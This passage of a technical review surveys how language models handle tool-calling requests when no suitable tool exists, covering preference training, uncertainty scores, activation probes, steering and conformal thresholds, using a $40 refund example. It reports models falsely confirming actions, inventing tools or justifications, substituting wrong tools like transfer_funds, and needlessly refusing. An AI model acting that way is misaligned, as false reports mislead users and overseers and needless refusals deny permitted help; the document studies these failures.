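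where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds.

Suppose the frozen copy is six times as likely to call `transfer_funds` for the refund request as to decline honestly. At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the call and the honest decline equally likely, the bracket becomes log 6, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.15.

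Half of Ross and colleagues' preference data pairs the right type of response with a wrong type, such as a refusal with a call. To protect the model's calling ability, the other half pairs a correct call with a damaged copy, which might lack a required parameter or contain a wrong value. They trained two sizes of Mistral-NeMo-Minitron:

| Model and training | When2Call accuracy | Irrelevant tools declined (BFCL) | Correct calls (BFCL) |
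|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, existing tool data | 47.8% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, plus fine-tuning examples | 67.8% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, plus preference training | 69.1% | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, existing tool data | 49.1% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, plus fine-tuning examples | 68.2% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, plus preference training | 70.0% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

The same pipeline generated the training data and the When2Call test, so the BFCL columns are better evidence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are out-of-registry and the BFCL rates for the 8B model apply. Per 1,000 requests, fine-tuning would prevent about 12 wrong calls but lose about 45 correct ones, while preference training would prevent about 21 and lose none.

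Only the preference data contains damaged calls, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that the choice of examples and training method can matter a great deal. Ross and colleagues tried a cruder approach, pairing tools with unrelated questions at random. This also improved When2Call scores, but it made the model call tools too rarely.

### Asking for other tools

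Relign, the training method from Xu and colleagues, gives a model two alternatives to calling an unsuitable tool or giving up. The model can use ChangeTools to request different tools or TalkToUser to ask the user for missing information.

ChangeTools is a good response to the refund request if `issue_refund` exists but isn't visible. If the registry has no refund tool, the model still has to tell the customer that it can't help.

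Relign trains a model in two stages. The first fine-tunes it on 10,000 tasks, of which 4,000 are unchanged, 3,000 have the wrong tools and 3,000 lack information that a call needs. In the second, the model attempts the same tasks, and GPT-4o sorts its actions into correct calls, uses of the two new actions, and hallucinated calls. DPO then trains the model to prefer them in that order.

Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate fell from 50.8% to 23.4% after the first training stage and to 14.6% after both stages. The share of tasks it completed without a hallucinated result rose from 65.3% to 77.2%. DPO alone reduced the hallucination rate only to 46.1%, perhaps because a model that hasn't learned the new actions rarely produces them, so there are few good examples to mark as preferred.

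These rates count repeated calls, malformed calls and invented inputs as well as wrong tools, so they are weaker evidence about missing tools than they appear. GPT-4o both sorted the training examples and graded the test, so the trained model may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences.

### The same request with and without its tool

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to use new tools when they become available. It trains the model on each request at least twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. Other pairs start with a weak tool, which can only partly answer the request, and then add a stronger one. The model learns to rank the listed tools before it calls the best one.

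After GenTool training, Llama 3.1 8B made the right choice in 90.2% of test cases, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o. When trained on only one example from each pair, it scored 60.5%, though this also reduced the amount of training data. The researchers also tested requests that models had seen in training only with no suitable tool or only with a weak one, this time providing a new tool that fitted. GenTool models did much better on these requests than models trained in other ways, which is encouraging for companies that add tools such as `issue_refund` after training.

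In GenTool, the correct choice when no tool fits is an option called `generate_response`, which has the model answer by itself. This would be risky in a payments assistant because the model could answer the refund request with a false confirmation.

The training also rewards the model for calling a weak tool when it has nothing better. A restaurant search that omits cuisines is still useful, but a model that treated `transfer_funds` as a weak refund tool would move money. He et al. were considering information requests like the restaurant search. Their training pairs would suit this assistant better if an honest refusal replaced `generate_response` and some of the weak tools were ones the model should not call.

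### The cost of repairing a reasoning model

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that reasoned before calling. First, they instructed it not to use any tools that weren't explicitly provided. Failures fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5% when the model had no tools and from 100% to 98.9% when it had an irrelevant one. The instruction was poorly suited to the second test because it doesn't forbid misusing a provided tool. It also doesn't tell the model what to do instead. A more direct instruction, to point out when no tool could be used, worked better on the Qwen models in SABEval.

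The second remedy was DPO, which trained the model to admit that a tool was missing rather than invent one and its result, and to call an available tool rather than refuse. Failure rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward on SynTool fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The model kept about half of its gain from learning to reason, and it still failed more often than before it learned to reason.

Reducing hallucination doesn't always make a model less useful. Yin and colleagues conclude that this tradeoff is unavoidable, but their evidence comes from one preference recipe on one model. Ross and colleagues' 8B model lost no accuracy on tool calls, and Xu and colleagues report better results even on tasks that the available tools could solve. On APIBench, which their training data didn't cover, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points when it had the right tool, while its hallucinations fell.

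Part of the difference may arise because SynTool tasks can require several calls, so one needless refusal can make the whole task fail. If a task needs four calls and a model needlessly refuses 5% of the time at each step, it can finish at most 81% of them. Yin and colleagues don't say how many of the lost tasks ended in a refusal, so the preference training may also have damaged other skills.

### Does reasoning help a model notice a missing tool?

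Results from two other studies conflict with those of *The Reasoning Trap*. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning mode made models better at recognising tasks their tools couldn't complete. In SABEval, reasoning reduced Qwen3-14B's wrong calls, but the model still made many. The conflict probably comes from differences in the tasks, in what counted as failure, and in whether the researchers trained a model to reason or used one that already could.

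The clearest difference between the two studies is in their prompts. Cheng and colleagues told every model to check whether its tools were sufficient, which gave the reasoning a specific question to answer. In the irrelevant-tool test, Yin and colleagues told reasoning models to think first and then call functions if needed, without mentioning declining. A model that follows this prompt may spend its reasoning on how to make a call. Yin and colleagues also gave non-reasoning models a slightly different prompt, so the two groups differed in more than reasoning.

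The no-tools test also requires the model to contradict the user, who asks for a tool by name as though the model had it.

The definition of failure also matters. Suppose a model reasons about the refund request, decides not to call `transfer_funds`, and tells the customer the refund is on its way. SABEval would count this as correct because the model made no call, but Yin and colleagues would count it as a failure.

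Yin and colleagues don't break failures down by type, but their results suggest that such cases are common. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B failed 36.2% of their irrelevant-tool test, whereas in SABEval it almost never called a randomly chosen tool. Many of the failures were therefore probably direct answers or calls to invented tools, unless the prompt made the model far more willing to call an irrelevant tool.

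But this can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also counted a direct answer as a failure and still found that reasoning helped. That makes the prompt the more likely cause. The benefit of a separate planner in the same study also supports this.

Training a model to reason is also different from switching reasoning on. The rise from 34.8% to 90.2% came from reinforcement learning on tasks that always had a solution. Switching reasoning on in the two Qwen3 models raised failures by 1 to 4 points in three comparisons and by 21 points in the fourth, under a prompt that encouraged calls. Researchers could settle the matter by giving one model the same requests under both kinds of prompt, with reasoning on and off, and reporting wrong calls, invented tools and false answers separately.

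Until then, developers have no good reason to turn reasoning off just to get more honest refusals. They would do better to tell the model to check first whether any tool does what the customer asked, and then to compare results with reasoning on and off for requests such as the $40 refund. The test should count a false confirmation as a failure even when the log shows no tool call.

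## Can uncertainty scores or internal activations show that no tool fits?

Uncertainty scores and activations can both reveal some wrong tool calls, but researchers have hardly tested either on requests that almost match an available tool. An uncertainty score measures how far a model ranks its output above the alternatives, and a model can rank `transfer_funds` far above them even when the user asks for a refund. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, seem to hold more information, but most experiments have used them to predict something other than whether a fitting tool exists.

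Uncertainty scores and internal activations both also need a threshold for deciding that no tool fits. Statistical methods can set one with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee no longer holds when customers start asking for something new.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

A language model gives each token it writes a probability, so a system can score a call without training anything. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared eight such scores on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The simplest is G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood), which adds up the model's uncertainty over a whole call:

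$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token the model generates when it always picks the most probable next token. A higher score means the model is less certain. One related score averages over the tokens, and another uses only the least certain token.

Other scores need several outputs (ten in this study). Semantic entropy groups the outputs that make the same call and computes $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of group $c$. If all ten outputs make the same call to `transfer_funds`, the result is 0. If seven make that call and three decline in the same way, it is 0.61.

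The requests came from BFCL, including 240 irrelevance items with one function each. A correct refusal contains no call to score, so the researchers kept only the irrelevance items where a model made a call anyway, which left between 37 and 215 per model. The test therefore measures whether a score can catch a needless call after the model has failed to decline. These are the average AUROCs for telling correct calls from wrong ones:

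| Score | Answerable requests | With irrelevance items |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 76% | 78% |
| Average token | 71% | 77% |
| Least certain token | 72% | 74% |
| Semantic entropy | 72% | 74% |
| Entropy without grouping | 68% | 75% |
| Asking the model if its call is right | 68% | 71% |
| Length of the call | 61% | 49% |

G-NLL did best and needs only one output. Counting only the tokens that carry a decision, such as function names and argument values, raised its result from 78% to 80%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found a similar pattern when models extracted data in JSON, which many tool calls also use. Two scores based on token probabilities reached 79% and 82%, compared with 68% for semantic entropy.

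On BFCL's simplest requests, adding the irrelevance items raised G-NLL's AUROC from 77% to 81%. The added items changed only the set of wrong calls, so needless calls were probably a little easier to catch than calls with wrong arguments. But the study didn't vary how closely a request matched the wrong tool, so its results may not hold for the refund example.

### Why a substitution can look certain

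Models usually assign high probability to the tokens in a tool call. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 when models answered ordinary questions. The prompt contains the function names and most of the values, and the required format determines much of the rest. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added a parameter that didn't belong in the call. All the sampled outputs repeated the mistake and differed only in punctuation.

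A request such as "Refund $40 from the gym to my current account" could produce a wrong call with high confidence. Suppose the model opens a call with probability 0.95 and then writes `transfer_funds` and its three arguments with a combined probability of 0.98. G-NLL is $-\log(0.95 \times 0.98)$, or 0.07. Suppose another customer asks for an ordinary transfer to someone with an unusual name. The model opens the call with probability 0.99, writes the name correctly with probability 0.70 and writes the rest with probability 0.98, so G-NLL is 0.39. Any G-NLL threshold low enough to reject the refund call would also reject the correct transfer.

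Low entropy means only that the model would keep producing the same output. The model might do so because the tool fits, or because the request supplies values for the wrong tool's parameters, as in SABEval.

Checking whether repeated attempts agree misses many wrong calls, because a model can make the same mistake each time. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) ran each request three times and flagged calls that changed. Nearly every flagged call was wrong, but the method caught only 45% of a Qwen model's wrong calls, and 73% and 79% of those from two other models. The wrong calls included wrong arguments as well as wrong tools.

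*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in question answering. When Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions, many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero, so entropy couldn't separate them. A classifier trained on the model's activations gave those answers different scores, often with higher risk scores for the wrong ones. Overall, the classifier had a higher AUROC than entropy for Qwen (89% against 84%) but a lower one for a small Llama model (81% against 88%). Combining the two generally worked better than entropy alone.

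### What a linear probe can detect

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many examples, saves the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a chosen layer and token position, and labels each example 0 or 1. The probe then learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

comes close to the label, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The language model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The labels therefore determine what a successful probe has shown.

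In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) probed two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether they would call a tool on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 95% in three. These early predictions agreed with those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, but not always, so the reasoning seems to change some decisions.

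A probe can accurately predict a model's choice even when that choice is wrong. If Qwen is about to call `transfer_funds` for a refund that no available tool can handle, an accurate probe predicts a call. We can't infer from this whether Qwen also represents the fact that no tool fits.

The researchers then tested whether the early signal influences the decision. They took the average activations from cases where the model called a tool and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting the resulting vector as it ran. At the strongest settings, adding the vector caused calls in 21% to 79% of cases where the model had made none, and subtracting it prevented 11% to 58% of calls. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, which suggests that the tool-call vector itself caused these changes.

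In one example, similar to the refund request, a user asks to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool is `set_volume`. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons that the user may want to play the song and that `set_volume` is the available tool, so it should set the volume to 100. When steering caused a call, the models often invented facts or intentions to justify it, so fluent reasoning in favour of a call isn't good evidence that the tool fits.

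In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each task by whether the model failed to solve it without a tool. Their probes predicted this label with AUROCs of 89% to 96% across six models. But the right tool was always available, so these results don't show whether probes can detect that no suitable tool exists.

Using such a probe could make substitution more likely. Sun and colleagues' system starts the model's response with "I need to use a tool for this question." when it predicts that a tool is needed. If `issue_refund` is missing, that opening may push the model towards `transfer_funds`.

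None of the studies here trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether any visible tool fits a request, but such a probe might work. SABEval reduced wrong calls by rescaling attention, which suggests that at least some models process the mismatch between request and tools internally. Researchers would need to train the probe on the same requests with and without the right tool to avoid the problem that Outlier Exposure has with new tools.

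### Judging a call from inside the model

Two other methods estimate whether a call is correct after the model has written it. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, start from the idea that a call deserves less trust if it takes shape only in the model's last few layers. Their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), works as follows:

1. Let the model write a call, and record the probability of its tokens.
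2. Turn the activations at each earlier layer into text, as if that layer were the last one.
3. Measure how similar each of these texts is to the final call.
4. Give the similarities and the token probability to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that the call is correct.

The researchers tested MICE on queries for 50 tools. A correct call earned 1 point, no call earned 0, and a wrong call lost 1 point at medium risk or 9 at high risk. The average points per query for Llama 3 8B were:

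| Source of confidence | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Best recalibrated probability | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE (random forest) | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| The same, without the tool in training | 0.011 | −0.016 |
| Never calling a tool | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At high risk, raw probabilities were much worse than never calling a tool. MICE avoided that loss, but its gain was equivalent to only 24 correct calls per 1,000 queries. When the training data left out the tool being tested, the random forest version of MICE did slightly worse than never calling, and the logistic regression version did as well as never calling. The paper's claim that MICE generalises to unseen tools is therefore weak for high-risk tools, where it matters most, such as a newly added tool that moves money.

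Healy and colleagues use activations from only the last layer. They combine those at the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket, then train a small neural network on them to recognise wrong calls. The network was 86% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for the Qwen model and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. Running the request three times and checking for agreement was 94% to 95% accurate but takes more computation.

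It's hard to tell how many wrong calls the network caught. Its reported recall equals its accuracy for every model, as it would if recall were averaged over correct and wrong calls. The baselines' figures imply that only about 11% of the Qwen model's calls were wrong. If the network and the baselines were tested on the same calls, approving every call would have been about 89% accurate, well above the network's 74%.

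Neither study tested requests with no suitable tool. Both labeled each call by comparing it with a reference call, so wrong arguments counted as errors along with wrong tools. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to detect a malformed date but still accept a well-formed transfer call when the user had asked for a refund.

### Steering a model towards declining

If a system had detected that no tool fitted, it could use steering to make the model decline. Cai and colleagues built steering vectors for calling, clarifying and abstaining from 2,700 pairs of responses for each action. Both responses in a pair were to the same request with the same tools available, but only one took the desired action. The researchers compared several ways of computing the vectors against a prompt that described the desired behaviour.

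The first three columns below show how often a model made the right initial decision and responded appropriately. The last two show how often it also made the right call after the user supplied the missing input or tool:

| Model | Unsteered | Prompted | Best steering | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
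| Gemma 2 9B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 46.3% | 45.3% | 26.5% |

Steering did slightly better than the prompt on Qwen's first decision and worse in every other comparison in the table. In longer conversations, the best steering method beat the prompt for all three models, but success rates were only 1% to 11%. The scores combine the three actions, so the results for abstaining alone may be better or worse.

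Steering also can't detect that a tool is missing. A vector for abstaining pushes the model towards refusing every request, so the system first needs a way to decide when to apply it. If the vector stays on after the company adds `issue_refund`, it might make the correct call less likely.

### How sure should the system be?

Once a system has a probability that a call is right, the costs of its possible mistakes determine the threshold. Suppose that a right call costs nothing, a wrong call costs 20 and declining costs 1. If the call is right with probability $p$, making it costs $20(1-p)$ on average. Calling is cheaper than declining when

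$$20(1 - p) < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.95$$

If a wrong call has a penalty of $c_w$ and declining has a penalty of $c_d$, the system should call a tool only if the probability $p$ that the call is correct exceeds $1 - c_d/c_w$. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. For example, if a wrong balance lookup has a penalty of 2 and declining has a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5.

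The simple rule charges the same for every refusal, although a needless one does more harm than a correct one. Subramani and colleagues give a version that values the four outcomes separately:

$$\tau = \frac{u_{tn} - u_{fp}}{(u_{tp} - u_{fn}) + (u_{tn} - u_{fp})}$$

Here $u_{tp}$ and $u_{fp}$ are the values of making a right call and a wrong one, while $u_{fn}$ and $u_{tn}$ are the values of holding back a right call and a wrong one. With values of 0, −20, −1 and −1, the threshold is again 0.95. If holding back a wrong call has a value of 0 instead, the threshold rises only to 0.952.

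Chow's rule works only if $p$ is a realistic probability. In Ye and colleagues' tests, tokens averaged a probability of 0.97, but fewer than 90% of the calls on answerable requests were correct. A developer who used the average token probability as $p$ would approve many calls that the rule should block. At 90% accuracy, the average loss per call would be 2, twice the loss from declining.

A developer can correct such overconfidence by comparing past scores with actual results. The correction changes the probability attached to each score but normally leaves the ranking of requests unchanged. If refund requests and ordinary transfers get the same score, they still get the same probability afterward.

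### Acting on some requests and declining others

Selective prediction means acting only when a risk score is low enough. Phillips and colleagues describe a system by its coverage (the share of requests it acts on) and its selective risk (the error rate on those requests). A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a looser threshold lets the system act on more requests.

For example, suppose a model proposes ten calls. We rank them from most to least certain, and the second, eighth and tenth are wrong:

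| Calls made | Coverage | Wrong calls | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The second call could be a transfer made with high confidence in response to a refund request. That one error would keep the system's risk at 14% or higher unless it made only one call. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor when Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions. With entropy scores alone, the error rate stayed above 15% unless the system declined almost every question. Adding the classifier trained on activations lowered the error rate.

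Even a useful uncertainty score rejects many correct calls. On BFCL requests that need several calls and include unnecessary functions, Ye and colleagues raised accuracy from 79% to 86% by declining the least certain 30%. Those figures imply that for every 30 requests declined, about 19 answers were right and 11 were wrong. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when the data included irrelevance items.

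### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past requests may have done so by luck. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set one with a statistical guarantee. Traditional conformal prediction returns a set of answers that probably includes the right one, which is little use to an assistant that must either make a transfer or not. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead control the error rate among the answers a system gives. They tested their method on question answering, but its steps would apply to tool calls in the same way:

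1. Choose a maximum error rate $\alpha$, an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds.
2. Run the model on a calibration set, recording each call's uncertainty and whether it was right.
3. For each threshold $t$, count the calls it accepts, $n(t)$, and compute the share of them that are wrong, $\hat{R}(t)$.
4. Add a margin for chance, which gives the upper bound $B(t)$ below.
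5. Use the loosest threshold with $B(t) \le \alpha$. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

$$B(t) = \hat{R}(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2\,n(t)}}$$

Suppose the payments company wants at most 5% wrong calls, tolerates a 10% chance of failure and tries ten thresholds. If a threshold accepts 2,000 calibration calls and 20 are wrong, the bound is 1% plus 3.4%, or 4.4%, so the threshold passes. If it accepts 500 calls and five are wrong, the error rate is still 1%, but the bound is 7.8%, so the threshold fails.

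An exact bound for yes-or-no errors needs less data. If there were no errors, 90 accepted calls would be enough to certify the 5% target, compared with 922 under the formula above. The list of thresholds must not depend on the calibration results, and dividing $\delta$ by $K$ accounts for trying several thresholds. The paper's printed algorithm omits both precautions, so developers should follow the version in its proof.

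The guarantee limits the average error rate, while Chow's rule applies to each call. If the assistant accepts 900 ordinary requests with 1% errors and 100 refund-like requests with 40% errors, the overall error rate is 4.9%, which meets the company's 5% target even though 40 of those last 100 customers get the wrong transaction.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration requests and a future request wouldn't change their joint probability. In practice, future requests have to come from the same mix as the calibration set, and the model, registry and prompt have to stay the same. The proof makes the slightly stronger assumption that requests are drawn independently from that mix.

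### When customers ask for something new

A new kind of out-of-registry request breaks this assumption. Suppose the company calibrates its threshold while `issue_refund` is available and 1% of accepted calls are wrong, then withdraws the tool. If refund requests make up 10% of accepted calls, and the model now confidently calls `transfer_funds` for all of them, the error rate rises to 10.9%. This exceeds the guaranteed limit of 5%, which was valid only for the registry that included `issue_refund`.

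The same thing can happen without any change to the registry. If the company launches a subscription, customers may ask to pause it, but the calibration set contains no such requests. A larger calibration set from before the launch would give a more precise estimate of the old error rate but wouldn't help with the new requests. Energy and distance scores have the same limitation if a developer calibrates them on old requests.

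Kotte examines when these guarantees are possible for structured outputs, using data extraction, question answering and classification but not tool calls. One result sets a minimum for how often a system must abstain. Let $\mu$ be the error rate if it acts on everything, and suppose that each output is either right or wrong. If the system acts on a share $p$ of inputs with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, then even if every declined output was wrong,

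$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

If 300 of 1,000 proposed calls are wrong and the target is an error rate of 5% among accepted calls, the system must decline at least 264. Declining 264 is enough only if all of them are wrong. With a less accurate score, the system would also decline some correct calls, so it would have to decline more in total.

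The minimum is zero when $\mu$ is already below the target. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the assistant made 12 wrong calls among roughly 930, an error rate of 1.3%. It would meet a 5% target without declining any more requests, but it would still mishandle 24% of out-of-registry requests. A company that cares about those requests therefore needs a separate target for them.

Strict targets were rarely attainable in Kotte's experiments. Each of the three statistical bounds certified between 7% and 11% of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. When a threshold was calibrated on one dataset and used on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts its threshold as results come in also failed in 14. The new datasets had base error rates of at least 40%, so these failures reflect very hard tasks as well as the change of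 data.

Adjusting the threshold can't always help when a system learns whether an output was right only by acting on it. Kotte proves that if the inputs can also change in any way, no method can guarantee the target error rate at all times unless it never acts. A method that also received the correct answers for declined inputs kept to the target in all 16 cases, and on easier data it still acted on 65% to 97% of inputs.

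A payments company would normally get feedback only on the tool calls that were carried out. Customers complain about wrong transfers, but nobody records whether a declined call would have been right. Staff could fill part of that gap by checking a sample of declined requests, though the theoretical guarantee assumes feedback on all of them.

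## What should the system do once it knows that no tool fits?

For the $40 refund, the assistant should tell the customer that it can't issue refunds with its tools, and point them to someone who can. If the company has approved tools that the assistant hasn't been given, the assistant should search those first. It should call a related tool only if that tool would do what the customer asked, and `transfer_funds` wouldn't.

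| Response | When it is right | The $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is missing | Whenever the request stays unfulfilled | "I can't issue refunds with the tools I have. No money has moved." |
| Ask the user | The answer could change which tool fits | Only if the customer might mean something other than a refund |
| Search a larger catalogue | The model can't see every approved tool | Right if a refund tool may exist out of view |
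| Hand over to a person | Someone has access that the assistant lacks | Right if staff can issue refunds |
| Do part of the task | The part is useful alone and closes off no options | Look up the charge, if a tool allows it |
| Use a related tool | It achieves the user's goal | Wrong for `transfer_funds` |

### Refusing, asking and handing over

When no tool fits, the assistant should tell the user which function is missing and whether it has changed anything. If it stops halfway through a refund request without explaining, for example, the customer can't tell whether the refund is coming.

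When the customer's wording makes it unclear whether a tool fits, as with "get my $40 back", the assistant can ask what the customer means and say what it can't do in the same message: "Do you want to move $40 back from savings, or have a charge refunded? I can do the first but not the second."

An assistant can hand a request over to support staff only if it has a tool for doing so. The two-tool registry has no way to open a support ticket, so "I've passed this to our team" would be false. The most the assistant can do is give contact details, if the developer has supplied them. With a ticket tool, it should pass on the charge, the amount and anything it has already tried, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

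Handovers also take up staff time. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, more than 40% of the assistant's refusals were needless. Sending every refusal to staff would turn the needless ones into delays, which do less harm than outright refusals. A company with enough staff can therefore make its assistant more cautious about calling tools that move money.

### Doing part of the task

Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Frontier models cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed, so the user had no flight.

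The two halves of that request depend on each other, so completing one was worse than doing nothing. "Refund my $40 and tell me my balance" is different, because the balance is useful whatever happens to the refund. If the customer writes "Refund my $40 and send it to Sam" and the assistant can't make the refund, it shouldn't send Sam $40 of other money.

AgentAbstain classifies its 541 tools into 246 that look something up, 119 that check whether an action is valid, and 176 that change something. This classification suggests a safe order of work, in which an agent does all its lookups and checks first and makes a change only once it has a tool for every step that depends on that change. In the flight example, the agent would have found out about the seats before cancelling anything.

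### Searching on demand

Searching for another tool makes most sense when tools change often. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,588 tasks in 42 service domains, using six successive versions of a tool catalogue. Each version has 799 to 892 tools, and each update removes 120 to 200 and adds others. After an update, an agent that relied on `issue_refund` might need to find `reverse_charge` instead.

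Their system, STEWARD, chooses some tools at the start of a task and gives the agent two ways to find more:

- `retrieve_tools` takes a short description of the missing capability and returns up to five tools.
- `explore_capabilities` passes harder cases to a separate manager model. The agent states its goal and the missing capability, and can list tools that it has already tried. It can do this up to three times per task.

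The manager searches the whole catalogue and a library of procedures learned from earlier tasks. It can't run service tools or talk to the user, so its search has no side effects. It must read a tool's definition before recommending it and disclose when it replaces a withdrawn tool with an equivalent. Its report lists up to eight tools, the steps to follow, and any tools it ruled out and why. A program then checks that each recommended tool exists in the current catalogue before adding it to the agent's visible tools.

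For the refund, the agent would give "return a $40 charge to the customer" as its goal and "reverse a past charge" as the missing capability. If the catalogue contains `reverse_charge`, the manager can return it. If the closest tool is `transfer_funds`, a good report would list it as unsuitable because that tool leaves the charge in place. The manager may leave its list of tools empty, but its instructions don't cover what to do when no tool fits.

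In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, adding tool search during the task raised the success rate by 8.65 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two search functions. The complete system succeeded on 39.0% of tasks on average, compared with 36.4% for the best competing method.

The gain comes from finding tools that exist. The benchmark excludes any update that would remove a capability, so every capability remains available in every version of the catalogue, and an agent never has to conclude that a tool is missing.

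The scoring also ignores some harmful substitutions. A task succeeds if

$$\Delta^{\text{gold}} \subseteq \Delta^{\text{agent}}$$

where $\Delta^{\text{gold}}$ is the set of required database changes and $\Delta^{\text{agent}}$ is the set of changes the agent made. An agent that moved $40 between the wrong accounts and then found the refund tool would pass, as long as the transfer didn't undo a required change.

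### A larger catalogue still needs a "none" option

After a search, the agent has to decide whether any of the results fits, just as it did with its original tools. More tools mean more chances of a convincing mismatch. Suppose that each unsuitable tool independently has a probability $\epsilon$ of looking good enough to call. With $n$ unsuitable tools, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

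If $\epsilon$ is 0.01% (an invented figure), the chance is 0.02% with two tools, about 8.5% with 892 and about 80% with 16,000. Real tools aren't independent, but the calculation shows why an acceptance rule that works for a small registry may fail for a large one.

Searches in Δτ-Bench returned many extra tools. With GPT-5.5 running in the Codex agent program, the visible tools included 90% of those on the most efficient route through a task, but only 20% of the visible tools were on that route. Some of the other 80% may have been valid alternatives.

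A search can also miss the right tool. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search a catalogue of 16,000 tools over several rounds and then name the tools a task needs. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's searches found 72% of the needed tools, but its final answers included only 11%. After training, its searches found 68% and its answers included 51%, so the model improved by choosing better from what it found. GPT-5.5 included 57% of the needed tools in its final answers and named exactly the right set for 34% of requests.

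Every request in these tests also has a known set of right tools, so the tests don't measure whether a model detects when a needed tool is missing. During training, the model's final choice earns neither a reward nor a penalty if a search hasn't found all the needed tools. Dai and colleagues designed this to stop the model from learning to guess, but it also means the model isn't trained to report a failed search.

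A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no tool exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a refund tool, and the search finds existing tools 68% of the time. If the search finds no refund tool, the probability that one exists is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.32}{0.5 \times 0.32 + 0.5} \approx 24\%$$

The assistant should say only that it couldn't find a refund tool. If the registry has two tools, it should just read both definitions.

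Organising the catalogue by function might make a gap easier to notice. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) sorted public tools into a tree of functions and had models work down its branches instead of reading a flat list. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 70% of 100 tasks to a set standard with the tree, up from 61% with the flat list. The tree made no difference when 30 random tools were added, but raised the share from 54% to 66% when 50 were added. These uneven gains suggest that the results are quite noisy. In principle, a model that finds no branch for refunds could stop there, but the study didn't test requests with missing tools.

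### When can another tool stand in?

Researchers appear to disagree about whether an agent should try a tool that resembles the one it needs. Under AgentAbstain's strict standard, a model that finds a workaround and reports success on a task where it should abstain would fail. Cheng and colleagues likewise told models to avoid workarounds that use unrelated tools.

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training should guide an agent's trials of unfamiliar tools rather than suppress them. In their pilot study, models rewarded for matching known correct calls made fewer calls than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and also completed fewer tasks in apps they hadn't seen in training.

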